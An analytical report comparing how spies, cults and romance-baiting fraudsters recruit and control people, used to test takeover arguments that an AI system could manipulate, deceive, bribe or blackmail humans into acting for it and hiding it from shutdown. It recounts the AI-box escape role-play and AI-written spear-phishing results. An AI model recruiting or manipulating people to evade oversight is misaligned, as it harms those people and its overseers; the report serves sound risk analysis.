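# How spies, cults and fraudsters recruit and control people, and whether an AI could do the same

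## What it means to recruit a human agent

Recruiting a human agent means persuading a person to act secretly for someone else, often against an employer, a country or the person's own interests. Intelligence services train officers to do this. Religious cults and fraud gangs similarly approach strangers, win their trust and lead them into acts that do them serious harm.

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are also interested in the subject. An AI system can write and calculate, but it cannot carry a flask out of a laboratory, talk its way past a guard in a lobby or legally own a building. An AI system that pursued its own goals, or that a criminal or hostile government was using, might therefore try to get people to do such things for it. Whether it would succeed depends largely on how hard it is to turn a person, meaning to get them to work for you against their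 existing loyalties or interests.

### Three trades and what they want

An intelligence service recruits people for their access to things it cannot reach itself, such as a document, a building or a machine. The recruit steals secrets or helps with sabotage. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists what a spy risks: execution, long imprisonment, and at the very least the loss of a job and a reputation. A spy also cannot enjoy the rewards openly. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, began selling secrets to the Americans in 1953. He spied successfully for about five years, and the Soviets later shot him.

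A cult wants lasting devotion. *Becoming a World-Saver*, by the sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965), describes a small American group that expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. Its converts typically lived together, paid their wages from menial jobs into a common treasury and spent their spare time looking for more converts. The paper distinguishes "verbal converts", who professed belief and did little else, from "total converts", who gave time and money and were the only ones of much use to the group.

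A fraud gang wants money. In romance baiting, the fraud most like spying and cult recruitment, a scammer builds an emotional bond through messages and then steers the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 145 insiders from this business and five of its victims. The victims thought they were getting rich with the help of someone who cared for them. Romance baiting shows how far a stranger can build trust by text, but we can learn only so much about espionage from it because, unlike most spies, a person who wires savings to a fake trading site has not knowingly betrayed anyone.

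### The vocabulary

Officers of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime service that preceded the CIA, often used "agent" both for themselves and for the people they recruited. Burkett keeps the word for the recruit and calls the recruiter a case officer. Marc Polymeropoulos, who spent 26 years at the CIA, complains in Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* that Hollywood still confuses the two. In this report, a human agent is a person recruited to act secretly on someone else's behalf. AI researchers have since given "agent" another meaning. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as email, a browser and payments. Most AI agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text and underlies today's chatbots. The handler is whoever directs a human agent after recruitment, and could in principle be a person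 or an AI system.

### The recruitment cycle

CIA training breaks the work into six stages, which Burkett sets out in order:

1. Spotting: the officer identifies people who could meet a particular need for intelligence.
2. Assessing: the officer checks whether a candidate really has the access, and starts to work out the candidate's motives, weak points and suitability.
3. Developing: the officer builds a relationship, learns more, and sees how the candidate responds to small tasks.
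4. Recruiting: the officer asks.
5. Handling: the officer trains the new human agent, sets tasks and collects the results.
6. Handing over or ending: another officer takes the case on, or the service closes it.

Soviet recruiters shared the American habit of building slowly towards the request. A Soviet manual described in ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026) treats the gradual growth of a relationship as a precondition of recruitment.

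The CIA's terms also describe much of what cults and fraud gangs do, though these groups don't use them. The table's cult column is based on Lofland and Stark, and its fraud column on Gressel and colleagues, who divide a romance-baiting fraud into three phases called Hook, Line and Sinker.

| Intelligence service | Cult | Romance-baiting fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Members preach to anyone who will listen | Hook: "wrong number" texts and dating profiles, sent out in bulk |
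| Assessing | Likely converts are under strain, seek religious answers and have reached a turning point in life | Hook: questions about job, family and investments; the gang drops poor prospects |
| Developing | A bond forms with a member, while ties outside the group are weak or give way | Line: weeks or months of daily messages |
| Recruiting | The person professes belief | Sinker: an invitation to invest |
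| Handling | Intensive contact turns a verbal convert into a total one | Sinker: small fake gains, then pressure for larger deposits |
| Handing over or ending | No counterpart in the model | A manager takes over before the Sinker; the gang vanishes once it has the money |

The fit is loose in places. Lofland and Stark held that their conditions were all necessary and together sufficient, but they studied only one group. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) tested the scheme on an American Buddhist movement and found little support for it as a whole. It did find support for the emotional bond and the intensive contact, so the "Developing" and "Handling" rows have better evidence behind them than the row about strain and turning points.

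The last row doesn't show how much easier it is to replace a handler who exists only as text. In espionage, a change of handler is dangerous because the human agent is often loyal to one officer, and an agent who has met that officer will notice a replacement. One agent told Polymeropoulos, "really I am spying for you, not the US government." In a scam compound (the guarded sites, many of them in Southeast Asia, where these gangs house their workers), low-level staff befriend the victim and must then pass the victim to a manager. If the victim knows the persona only through text, the manager can take it over without the victim noticing.

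Many recruits skip stages. A walk-in turns up at an embassy and offers to spy. Intelligence services also pay low-level agents, often hired online and easily replaced, to do simple covert jobs such as arson or surveillance, and put little effort into winning them over first. Some recruits never learn who they really work for. In a false flag recruitment, the recruiter misleads them about who the work is for. An intermediary, called a cut-out, can also keep the recruiter and recruit from ever knowing each other.

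Intelligence officers have traditionally used the acronym MICE (money, ideology, coercion or compromise, and ego) to explain why people agree to become agents. Burkett would replace it with RASCLS, which stands for six principles of influence drawn from social psychology.

### The argument from existence proofs

An existence proof shows that a thing is possible by pointing to a case where it has happened. Writers on AI takeover, the scenario in which AI systems seize control from humans, use the history of recruitment in this way, though seldom step by step. Laid out, the argument runs:

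1. Human beings have turned other human beings, using words, money and threats.
2. An AI system can send words, including threats, and can send money.
3. A plan to gain power might need only a few recruits with the right access.
4. So an AI system without a body could get what it needs through people.

Holden Karnofsky made an influential version of the argument in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Answering the objection that AI systems have no bodies, he suggests that they could win human allies by manipulation, deception, blackmail or honest promises of better treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the AI systems hard to find and switch off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book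 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or just ask them for help, and they point to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

Known spies are a poorer guide to recruiting than their number suggests, because many of them volunteered. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015*, a study for the US Defense Department, counts 67 Americans who began espionage or a related offence after 1990. Sixty percent volunteered. Of the rest, foreign intelligence services recruited 60% and family or friends 40%. Foreign services therefore recruited roughly 16 of these people in a quarter of a century. The phrase "words, money and threats" also leaves out much of what a case officer does. The officers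 Burkett describes share food and drink with their recruits and dress for the part, and Burkett considers the officer's presence the strongest reassurance a human agent gets. An AI system would have to work without meeting people in person, as romance-baiting gangs do most of the time.

There is strong evidence that AI systems can handle the conversational part of recruitment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes a study that found frontier AI more persuasive in conversation than the most expert and best-motivated humans the researchers could recruit. Training the humans did not appear to close the gap. However, getting someone to risk prison is much harder than winning them over in a conversation.

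*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a study by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, identifies uses for AI at every stage of the recruitment cycle. It envisages a system that holds hundreds of long, trust-building conversations at once. Yet it also maintains that winning the trust needed for treason is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform". These two positions are hard to reconcile, and the study cannot settle which is right because it rests on expert workshops and published sources, not on trials.

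The number of recruits an AI would need depends on its plan. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine might need only two helpers in a laboratory, because it would supply all the expertise. A less capable system would need recruits with more expertise of their own, and fewer people would qualify.

### Somebody, or this person

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion could mean either that somebody in a large population can be turned or that a particular person can be, such as a specific engineer or minister. History supports the first claim beyond reasonable doubt, but its support for the second is much weaker. Treating the two claims as the same makes the second look better supported than it is.

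A recruiter who can approach many people is much more likely to succeed than one who needs a particular person. Suppose each person approached agrees to help with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* people agrees is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance with 10,000 people is more than 99.99%. If the plan needs one of the 20 people who hold keys to a certain laboratory, the chance is about 2%. If it needs one named person, the chance is 0.1%.

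The calculation makes the mass approach look better than it is, because it leaves out the risk from refusals. At one in a thousand, a recruiter should expect about 999 refusals before the first success, and if one refuser in a hundred tells the authorities, that makes about ten reports. The OSS recognized this risk and told its officers to leave themselves a way out in case the candidate said no. The calculation also understates the odds for the targeted approach. A recruiter who cares about one person can study that person for months and look for the right moment, which may raise *p* well above one in a thousand. Often the target isn't the only option either, since a colleague may have the same access. SCSP's study opens with a fictional story, written by an LLM, in which the software recommends a closer look at a researcher's colleague as a second way in.

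Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay makes both claims. Any of millions of people could rent servers. But the essay also suggests that AI systems might use threats to make political leaders or the chief executives of AI companies cooperate. Those are particular people, and some of them have bodyguards and security services.

Some of the favourite examples in this debate show that some people can be recruited, but not that a chosen person can be. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what an AI that was trying to gather supporters might achieve. But the users who protested had selected themselves, and protesting required very little of them. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* offers religion as proof that human proxies are easy to find, then concedes that adult converts are hard to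 win because adults already hold competing beliefs. Both claims can be true, since a religion can grow through the few people who come to it even if it would fail with almost every adult it chose to target.

The best-known attempt to persuade particular people is Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment of 2002, which The Spectator recounts. A person played an AI locked in a box and had two hours of typed chat to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out, with nothing of value to offer. At least two gatekeepers opened the box, although they had been warned that the "AI" was dangerous. That is striking for text alone, but it was a role-play, and the gatekeepers didn't risk the severe punishment that a spy can face.

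### The cases nobody wrote down

Recruitment success rates are hard to estimate for spies, cults and fraudsters because most recorded cases are successes that later came to light.

Herbig's database is among the most careful public records of espionage. It covers 209 Americans who were convicted or prosecuted, or against whom there was clear evidence of spying or attempted spying. It leaves out Americans who declined a foreign officer's offer, which makes recruiting someone look easier than it is. Without the number of people approached, nobody can calculate a conversion rate, the share of people at one stage of recruitment who go on to the next.

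The database also lacks the spies who were never caught. Herbig has no doubt that there are more cases, some unpublished and others never uncovered, and notes that some of those added since 2008 had begun spying long before. Kim Philby started working for the Soviet Union in 1933 and came close to running MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for more than 16 years while the US Defense Intelligence Agency promoted her. If spies like these had retired undetected, they would be missing from the record, which would make recruitment look rarer and its methods clumsier than they are.

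Nobody knows the size of either gap, so we can't assume they cancel out. They can also distort the picture of who spies and why. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, helped give himself away by paying more than $500,000 in cash for a house on a salary of under $70,000. Montes took no salary from Cuba and made no such purchase. If spies who do it for money are easier to catch, figures on motive, which come from known spies, will overstate their share.

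Research on fraud also misses many of the people involved. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting perpetrators, and they found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field. Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, who had befriended victims themselves but had to pass them on before the theft. The five victims came from a support group. The sample includes nobody who deleted the first "wrong number" text, and such people may well be the great majority of those contacted.

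Records that count refusals come mainly from research on religious groups. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) followed people through the Unification Church's 21-day introductory workshops. 71% left after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined. But these figures leave out everyone who turned down the invitation to a workshop.

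## Finding the few who will say yes

Outsiders judge a recruiter by the recruits and rarely meet the people who listened and went home, so a recruiter who fails nine times out of ten can look irresistible. In the 1970s, anxious British parents heard that almost nobody could resist or reverse the techniques of the Unification Church, the new religion of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, but counts from the church's own workshops contradict this.

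### Who stayed at the workshops

In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) recounts following more than a thousand people who signed up in 1979 for the church's residential workshops in and around London. About 90% had no further involvement, and most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. Summarising her book *The making of a moonie* (1984), The Spectator (1984) reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later, while other summaries give 8% and just under 4%.

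Barker found the same difference between people's impressions and the actual count when she said on the radio that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain. Many indignant listeners complained to the station, and one campaigner protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. She replied that membership could stay small even if hundreds had joined, because so many left again.

Galanter's American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group*, had 104 potential converts according to Barker, so roughly 74 people went home after the first two days, 30 carried on and nine joined. About three in ten got through each stage. The people who carried on after the second day already felt closer to the group, and accepted more of its creed, than those who left. Among the 30, belief and closeness no longer separated the joiners from the later dropouts, but the joiners had weaker personal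 ties outside the church. This is thin evidence, with only about nine joiners, though it matches the weak outside ties in Lofland and Stark's model.

Some psychologists who study cults reply that 4% is a remarkably high rate for so large a commitment. They compare it with Billy Graham's revival meetings, where about 1% of the audience came forward and then returned to their jobs and families. The comparison is imperfect, because people at a residential workshop had already agreed to give up more than an evening. But the psychologists are right that a low success rate doesn't make the workshops harmless or ineffective. The church didn't need most attendees to join, and very few of the 4% would have become full-time members without any contact with it, whether or not one calls what happened to them brainwashing.

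### How many people a recruiter needs

If people decide independently and each says yes with probability *p*, a recruiter who approaches *n* people has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting at least one recruit. For a 95% chance, the recruiter has to approach *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) people, which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Chance that any one person agrees | People needed for a 95% chance of at least one recruit | Chance with one named person |
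|---|---|---|
| 9% (Galanter's joiners) | 32 | 9% |
| 4% (Barker's members after two years) | 74 | 4% |
| 0.1% (illustration) | about 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% (illustration) | about 30,000 | 0.01% |

A recruiter who needs one particular engineer can't escape the last column by asking 74 times, because the 74 answers would not be independent.

The 4% rate doesn't apply to strangers, because people who attended a workshop had already chosen to come. BRIN, a catalogue of British data on religion, lists Barker's survey as covering 1,621 people who had applied to attend. As an illustration, if one in a hundred people approached in the street went on to a workshop, the success rate per person approached would be 0.04%, and the recruiter would need to approach almost 7,500 people instead of 74.

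It is an equally strong assumption that each person's answer is independent of everyone else's. People warn each other, and a whole campaign can fail for a single reason, such as a newspaper story or a platform that blocks the sender. If a pitch is equally likely to be good, in which case 8% of people agree, or hopeless, in which case nobody does, the average is still 4%. But the chance of getting at least one recruit from 74 people is only about 50%, and approaching more people barely raises it. A recruiter would do better to try several different pitches.

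### People who volunteer

The easiest way to find a willing person is to let that person come to you. In Herbig's records of American spies, volunteers made up 51% of those who began spying before 1980, 64% of those who began in the 1980s and 59% of those who began later. Across the three periods, 120 of the 207 spies volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57 (28%), and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. A friend or relative has often known the candidate for years, while a case officer would need months to build that familiarity.

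Many of the volunteers telephoned an embassy or walked into one, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies most likely to welcome them. Some of an intelligence service's most productive work is therefore being easy to reach and then checking who has turned up. A walk-in has already decided to take the risk, so the officer can skip much of the persuasion.

Volunteers can make contact through a website as well as an embassy. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman with a security clearance on an American destroyer, ordered videos from a London-based jihadist site around 2000 and began writing to the people behind it. British police later found a plan of his battle group's voyage to the Persian Gulf on a disk at the home of the site's founder. A US court convicted Abujihaad of disclosing classified information. Herbig counts him among the volunteers. The site's publishers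 had reached him by putting out material that appealed to a certain kind of reader.

The drawback of volunteers is that a recruiter can't choose what they have access to. Edward Buchanan offered secrets to the East Germans and the Soviets in 1985 while he was still an Air Force trainee with no classified documents to sell. Volunteers can also be incompetent or planted by the other side. In the 1980s the authorities intercepted 39% of the spies in Herbig's study before they passed anything on, and she attributes the decade's poor record to young enlisted men who volunteered for money and usually failed.

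The same failures may inflate the share of volunteers. Brian Orr, a computer engineer who had worked on the network that controls American military satellites, sold data to an undercover FBI agent he took for a representative of China. The database counts him as a spy even though no foreign service got anything from him. Someone who rings an embassy is probably easier to catch than someone a trained officer quietly recruited, so volunteers may make up a smaller share of successful spies than the database's 58%.

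An AI system that stayed hidden would have trouble attracting walk-ins, since people can't volunteer to help a recruiter they don't know exists. It could pose as a cause or an employer, as people who hire saboteurs through online adverts do. A widely used chatbot would have less trouble, because people already come to it and tell it about themselves.

### Why a fraudster sends an unbelievable message

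When volunteers don't come, the recruiter has to spend effort on people who may never agree. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out how that expense affects a fraudster's choice of targets. His model has a population of *N* people and five other quantities:

- *d*, the density of viable targets, meaning the share of people who would pay up if the fraudster pursued them
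- *G*, the net gain from each viable target pursued
- *C*, the cost of pursuing somebody who yields nothing
- *tp*, the true positive rate, or the share of viable targets the fraudster pursues
- *fp*, the false positive rate, or the share of everybody else the fraudster pursues

The expected return is then *N* × [*d* × *tp* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *fp* × *C*]. The first term is income from people who pay, and the second is effort wasted on people who don't.

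A fraudster who pursues everyone has *tp* and *fp* both equal to 1, and profits only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a false lead costs. If false leads cost nothing, which is nearly true of spam, a single victim makes the campaign profitable.

Otherwise the fraudster must choose whom to pursue, which quickly gets harder as viable targets become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a false lead, and the fraudster can tell a random viable target from a random non-viable one 90% of the time. When one person in ten is viable, the fraudster profits most by pursuing 82% of the viable targets. When one in a hundred is, the figure drops to 34%, because pursuing the rest would waste too much effort on non-viable ones. So when viable targets become ten times rarer, the number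 of victims falls about 24-fold.

This may explain the absurd emails about stolen millions in West Africa. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes work, which is wasted on people who exchange messages for a while and then realise it is a fraud. An absurd story discourages these people from replying. A more believable email would draw more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but according to Herley it would make less money.

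Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates. The crude emails might come from beginners who copy an old format and mostly fail, while better fraudsters send something else. This is a fair objection to the explanation of the emails, which remains a conjecture, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Rare targets cause two further problems. A fraudster needs examples, perhaps hundreds, to learn what a viable target looks like, but can't find many without already knowing what to look for. And a strategy that is profitable on average can still bankrupt someone who is unlucky at the start. At $20 per lead and one success per thousand leads, a fraudster with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim.

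### When a lead costs almost nothing

An AI system that handles the correspondence lowers *C*. When *C* is small compared with *G*, the break-even density *C*/(*G* + *C*) falls almost in proportion to *C*. If false leads cost a hundredth as much, it becomes profitable to pursue everyone in a population where viable targets are nearly a hundred times rarer.

Herley's example also shows how cheaper labour helps a fraudster who selects targets. If one person in a hundred is still viable but a false lead costs one-eleventh as much, a success is worth 99 times what a false lead costs. The fraudster then does best by pursuing 82% of viable targets instead of 34%, and 18% of everyone else instead of 1.3%. In a population of 100,000, victims more than double, from 340 to about 820, while false leads, the people who would never have paid, rise 14-fold, from about 1,300 to 18,000. The fraudster also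 has less reason to open with an absurd story, because wasted conversations now cost little. If Herley is right about the old emails, AI-run fraud should look more believable from the first message.

Herley assumes that online fraudsters run a negligible risk of arrest, so his *C* is essentially the cost of labour. A spy recruiter also risks being reported by someone who refuses. Suppose labour costs $20 per lead, one refuser in a hundred reports the approach, and each report does $10,000 of damage to the operation. A false lead then costs $120, of which $100 is the risk of exposure. Even free AI labour would reduce the total by only a sixth. These numbers are invented, but labour savings matter less whenever exposure is the larger cost. An AI system working against its own developers might lose everything after a single report, and saving on labour would do little to protect it.

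By the same reasoning, Herley suggests defending against fraud by planting plausible but worthless targets, as hobbyists do when they waste a fraudster's time. In his model, a tenfold drop in the density of viable targets can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. Wasting the time of an AI that writes for pennies would achieve much less, but a decoy who reports the approach would still harm the operation.

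AI doesn't automatically solve the problem of learning whom to pursue. Fraud gangs deal with enough victims to learn which answers mark a poor prospect, but someone trying to predict who would betray a laboratory has very few known cases to learn from.

### Profiles and first messages written by AI

The best measurements of AI-written approaches come from research on phishing, in which an attacker emails someone to trick them into clicking a link or giving up a password. Spear phishing, which is tailored to one person, resembles the start of the recruitment cycle because the sender has to learn about a stranger and then write something the stranger will respond to.

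Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested this on 7,741 people as part of a university's security training. Starting from nothing but an email address, their system searched the web, had LLMs write a short profile and then generated an email to match. The click rates were:

| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
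|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% |
| Personalized by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalized by a human | 24.2% |

Using AI to personalize an email cost about three cents. The search found usable public information on 3,310 people, fewer than half of those it covered. People with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often, so a longer profile did not always make an email more effective.

The human lead may not last. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the Berlin institute behind the study, points out that the researchers used only simple models they could run locally. The participants also knew they were in a study and had already received security training. Stronger models and unsuspecting recipients would probably produce more clicks.

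In an earlier experiment with stronger models, human experts did no better than AI. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers, mostly using GPT-4o for the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing. Fully automated emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Letting a person correct the AI's work raised the rate only to 56%. The AI's profiles of recipients were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. A 2026 version, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, covers the same 101 participants, so it adds no independent support.

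That 54% is a poor guide to what strangers would do. Each group had only about 25 people, who had signed up for the study, stated their affiliation and field, and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The human experts also wrote one email for their whole group, whereas the AI tailored each email to its recipient. The larger trial gives a better idea of response rates, though the smaller one is more useful for judging how much the choice of model might matter.

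An AI can get clicks more cheaply than a human, even where the human writes better emails. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write to one target by hand. At the 24.2% click rate from the larger trial, each click would take about two hours and twenty minutes of skilled work. With AI emails at three cents each and a 10% click rate, each click would cost about 30 cents. The AI therefore suits someone who needs any willing person, but someone who has one chance with a named person might still prefer a human, at least over the small models in that trial.

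LLMs can also help catch such emails. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious a set of messages looked, it flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show how often it would raise false alarms in an ordinary inbox.

Clicking a link is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to become a human agent. It takes a second, the person expects no harm from it, and neither experiment asked anyone to keep a secret or break a rule. A click may give a phisher most of what they need, but it gives a recruiter only a lead. Sending 30,000 emails at three cents each would cost $900, so almost anyone can already afford first contact, though the later stages of recruitment are more expensive and dangerous.

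The profiles are also more useful for judging people's access than their willingness. The example in Heiding and colleagues' paper covers a researcher's interests, job, publications and colleagues. That would help a recruiter work out who can get into a laboratory and what subject might start a conversation. It would not show how strong the researcher's personal ties are, which separated the joiners from the late dropouts in Galanter's workshops. A recruiter would usually have to learn that by talking to the person.

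## Why people agree: money, ideology, coercion and ego

An officer who has found someone with the right access still has to work out why that person would take the risk. According to Burkett, a CIA officer asked why people spy will answer with money, ideology, coercion and ego, known as MICE.

People usually credit the list to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979 and published a memoir in 1988. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) traces it to that memoir but says the idea was probably popular before then. ChinaFile credits the FBI instead. Whoever coined it, the list summed up the common sense of intelligence work and did not come from research.

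### A case for each letter

Pyotr Popov, who spied for the Americans inside Soviet military intelligence, did it for money, at least on the surface. He had both a wife and a mistress to support.

Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba without a salary, is a standard example of someone motivated by ideology. Speaking about American policy towards Cuba at her sentencing in 2002, she said she "felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself".

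According to Herbig, recruiters in the early Cold War typically coerced a person by threatening relatives in communist Eastern Europe or by threatening to reveal that the person was gay. The first threat lost its force when the Iron Curtain fell, and the second as Americans became more accepting of gay people. CIA trainers discourage coercion anyway, because people who spy under threat tend to do as little as they can.

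Ego is the vaguest of the four. Levchenko used it to mean a taste for challenge and adventure, which fits Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow and enjoyed beating the system. Other writers use it to mean vanity, or an officer's resentment at being passed over for promotion.

Advice to recruiters did not always put money first. The OSS gave its wartime recruiters a list of steps that ended, in capitals, with "Do not try to buy people". It told them to suit the appeal to the person, for example by approaching a priest on religious grounds. The OSS mostly recruited people living under enemy occupation, who already had a reason to resist, while Cold War officers needed officials inside communist governments, many of whom had benefited from the system. The change in advice may therefore reflect a change in the people recruited, and it doesn't show that money works better than patriotism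 on the same person.

### What moved 209 American spies

The best public figures on motive come from Herbig's database of American spies. Coders followed a codebook and worked from newspapers, biographies and other open sources. They recorded every motive they found for each person and, where there were several, judged which came first. The table shows each motive's share of all motives recorded for people who began spying in each period.

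| Motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Divided loyalties | 17% | 14% | 22% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| Coercion | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Thrills | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Recognition or ego | 2% | 5% | 13% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, so it covers more than ideology. Ingratiation is the wish to please someone, such as a lover, parent or handler.

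These figures are shares of motives, not of people. The coders found about 1.5 motives per person in the first period and 2 in the last, which shrinks every motive's share even if it moved just as many people. Money played some part for 60% of people in the first group, 78% in the second and 55% in the third. It has clearly declined as a motive since the 1980s, but it is not much less common among the latest spies than among the earliest. Disgruntlement seems to fall in the table, but the share of people it moved rose from 25% to 30%. By the same measure, recognition rose from 3% to 27%, and ingratiation from 9% to 33%.

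However, the coders judged recognition to be the main motive for only two of the 209 people, compared with 102 for money. A recruiter who could offer only praise would therefore have few precedents.

Herbig admits that ranking motives is subjective. For some spies, the only evidence is what they said after their arrest, when they had every reason to make themselves look better. The latest group also contains more leakers and people who broke export controls, so part of the change may come from what the authorities now treat as espionage. And since most of the 209 volunteered, the table doesn't show which motives a recruiter can use most effectively.

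Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, had several motives for giving information to Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman secretly working for China. Kuo paid for Bergersen's meals, his trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there, and suggested he might become a partner in a defence consulting firm. An FBI camera filmed Kuo tucking folded bills into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen thought his information was going to Taiwan, so this was also a false flag recruitment. Herbig ranks money first among Bergersen's motives, followed by a wish to please a generous friend and the hope of a better career.

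### Burkett's alternative

Burkett thinks MICE leads officers to treat the people they recruit as bundles of weaknesses. An officer who believes a human agent works only for money will try to control that person with money. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, a post-war operations officer who had repeatedly seen American case officers cut off funds to enforce discipline. When this worked, it turned the human agent into "a mere pensioner", whose information was often unreliable.

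His replacement, RASCLS, takes its six principles from *Influence*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- Reciprocation: people feel obliged to return a favour, so the officer begins with one, such as help with a visa.
- Authority: people defer to those who seem powerful or expert, so the officer hints at a strong organisation in the background.
- Scarcity: an opportunity looks more valuable if it may soon disappear.
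- Commitment and consistency: people who have agreed to something small like to stay in line with it when a larger request follows.
- Liking: people warm to those who resemble them and praise them.
- Social proof: people look to what others have done, so the officer mentions earlier recruits who made the same choice.

Burkett's main example is Aldrich Ames. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, hoping to avoid bankruptcy. He planned to sell some information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence at the embassy, paid him and made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB's only concern was his security and that it would follow whatever rules he set. Then he asked how the KGB could protect Ames without knowing who could tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. He eventually received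 an estimated $2.7 million.

Under MICE, Ames's motive would be classed as money, perhaps with some fear of exposure. Burkett also sees liking in Cherkashin's flattery of Ames, authority and reciprocation in the way he made himself a partner in keeping Ames safe, and commitment and consistency in his offer of a steady income that would keep the arrangement going. Burkett reinterprets Popov's case in the same way. Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter, reminded him strongly of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime, and helped him look like a competent intelligence officer.

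The Ames story comes from Cherkashin's own memoir, and recruiters have an interest in making recruitment look skilful. Ames also had a simpler, selfish reason to betray every CIA source inside the KGB, because once he had sold his first secrets, any of them might find out and report him. Much of Cherkashin's skill was in pointing this out while sounding like a friend.

MICE lists reasons a person might spy, while RASCLS lists ways to get someone to say yes. An officer could easily use both, so RASCLS doesn't really replace MICE. Burkett is right that psychologists have run decades of experiments on influence, but he doesn't compare officers trained in one scheme with officers trained in the other. He also fits his six principles to old cases whose outcomes he already knows.

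### Failure and personal crisis

The psychiatrist David Charney thinks there is a deeper motive behind the usual ones. He advised the defence teams of three arrested spies, Hanssen, Earl Pitts and Brian Regan, and had long access to all three. Drawing on this access in *True Psychology of the Insider Spy*, Charney (2010) concluded that the decision to spy comes from "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". In CBS News' *Insider threat expert David Charney on why people spy*, he adds that this feeling coincides with a "perfect storm" of other troubles.

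Ames later described himself in similar terms. He said he had spied for the money, though less for what it could buy than as a sign that "Rick Ames was not a failure".

Herbig's data offer some support for the claim about personal troubles. A third of the 209 people reportedly had trouble with debt in the six months before they began spying. About 10% had marital problems, 10% had begun an affair and 9% had separated or divorced. The coders could identify an immediate trigger, such as a financial emergency or a row at work, for at most 39 people, although press reports would miss many of these. The larger problem is that there is no comparison group. Many people with security clearances have debts and unhappy marriages, and these figures can't show whether spies have more of them.

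Specialists also disagree about what kind of person reacts to a crisis by spying. The CIA's *Psychology of Espionage* stresses pathological traits, such as a sense of entitlement or a desire for power, as well as the crisis. NOIR4USA, which promotes Charney's ideas, holds that most insider spies are essentially normal people who make very poor choices in particular circumstances.

Charney's theory would explain why someone with a good salary and a secure job might still betray an employer. But it relies heavily on how three men explained themselves after their arrest. It is also hard to disprove, because if only the spy can say what counts as failure, outsiders can't tell whether a colleague who seems content is in despair.

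### Does the list predict who will spy?

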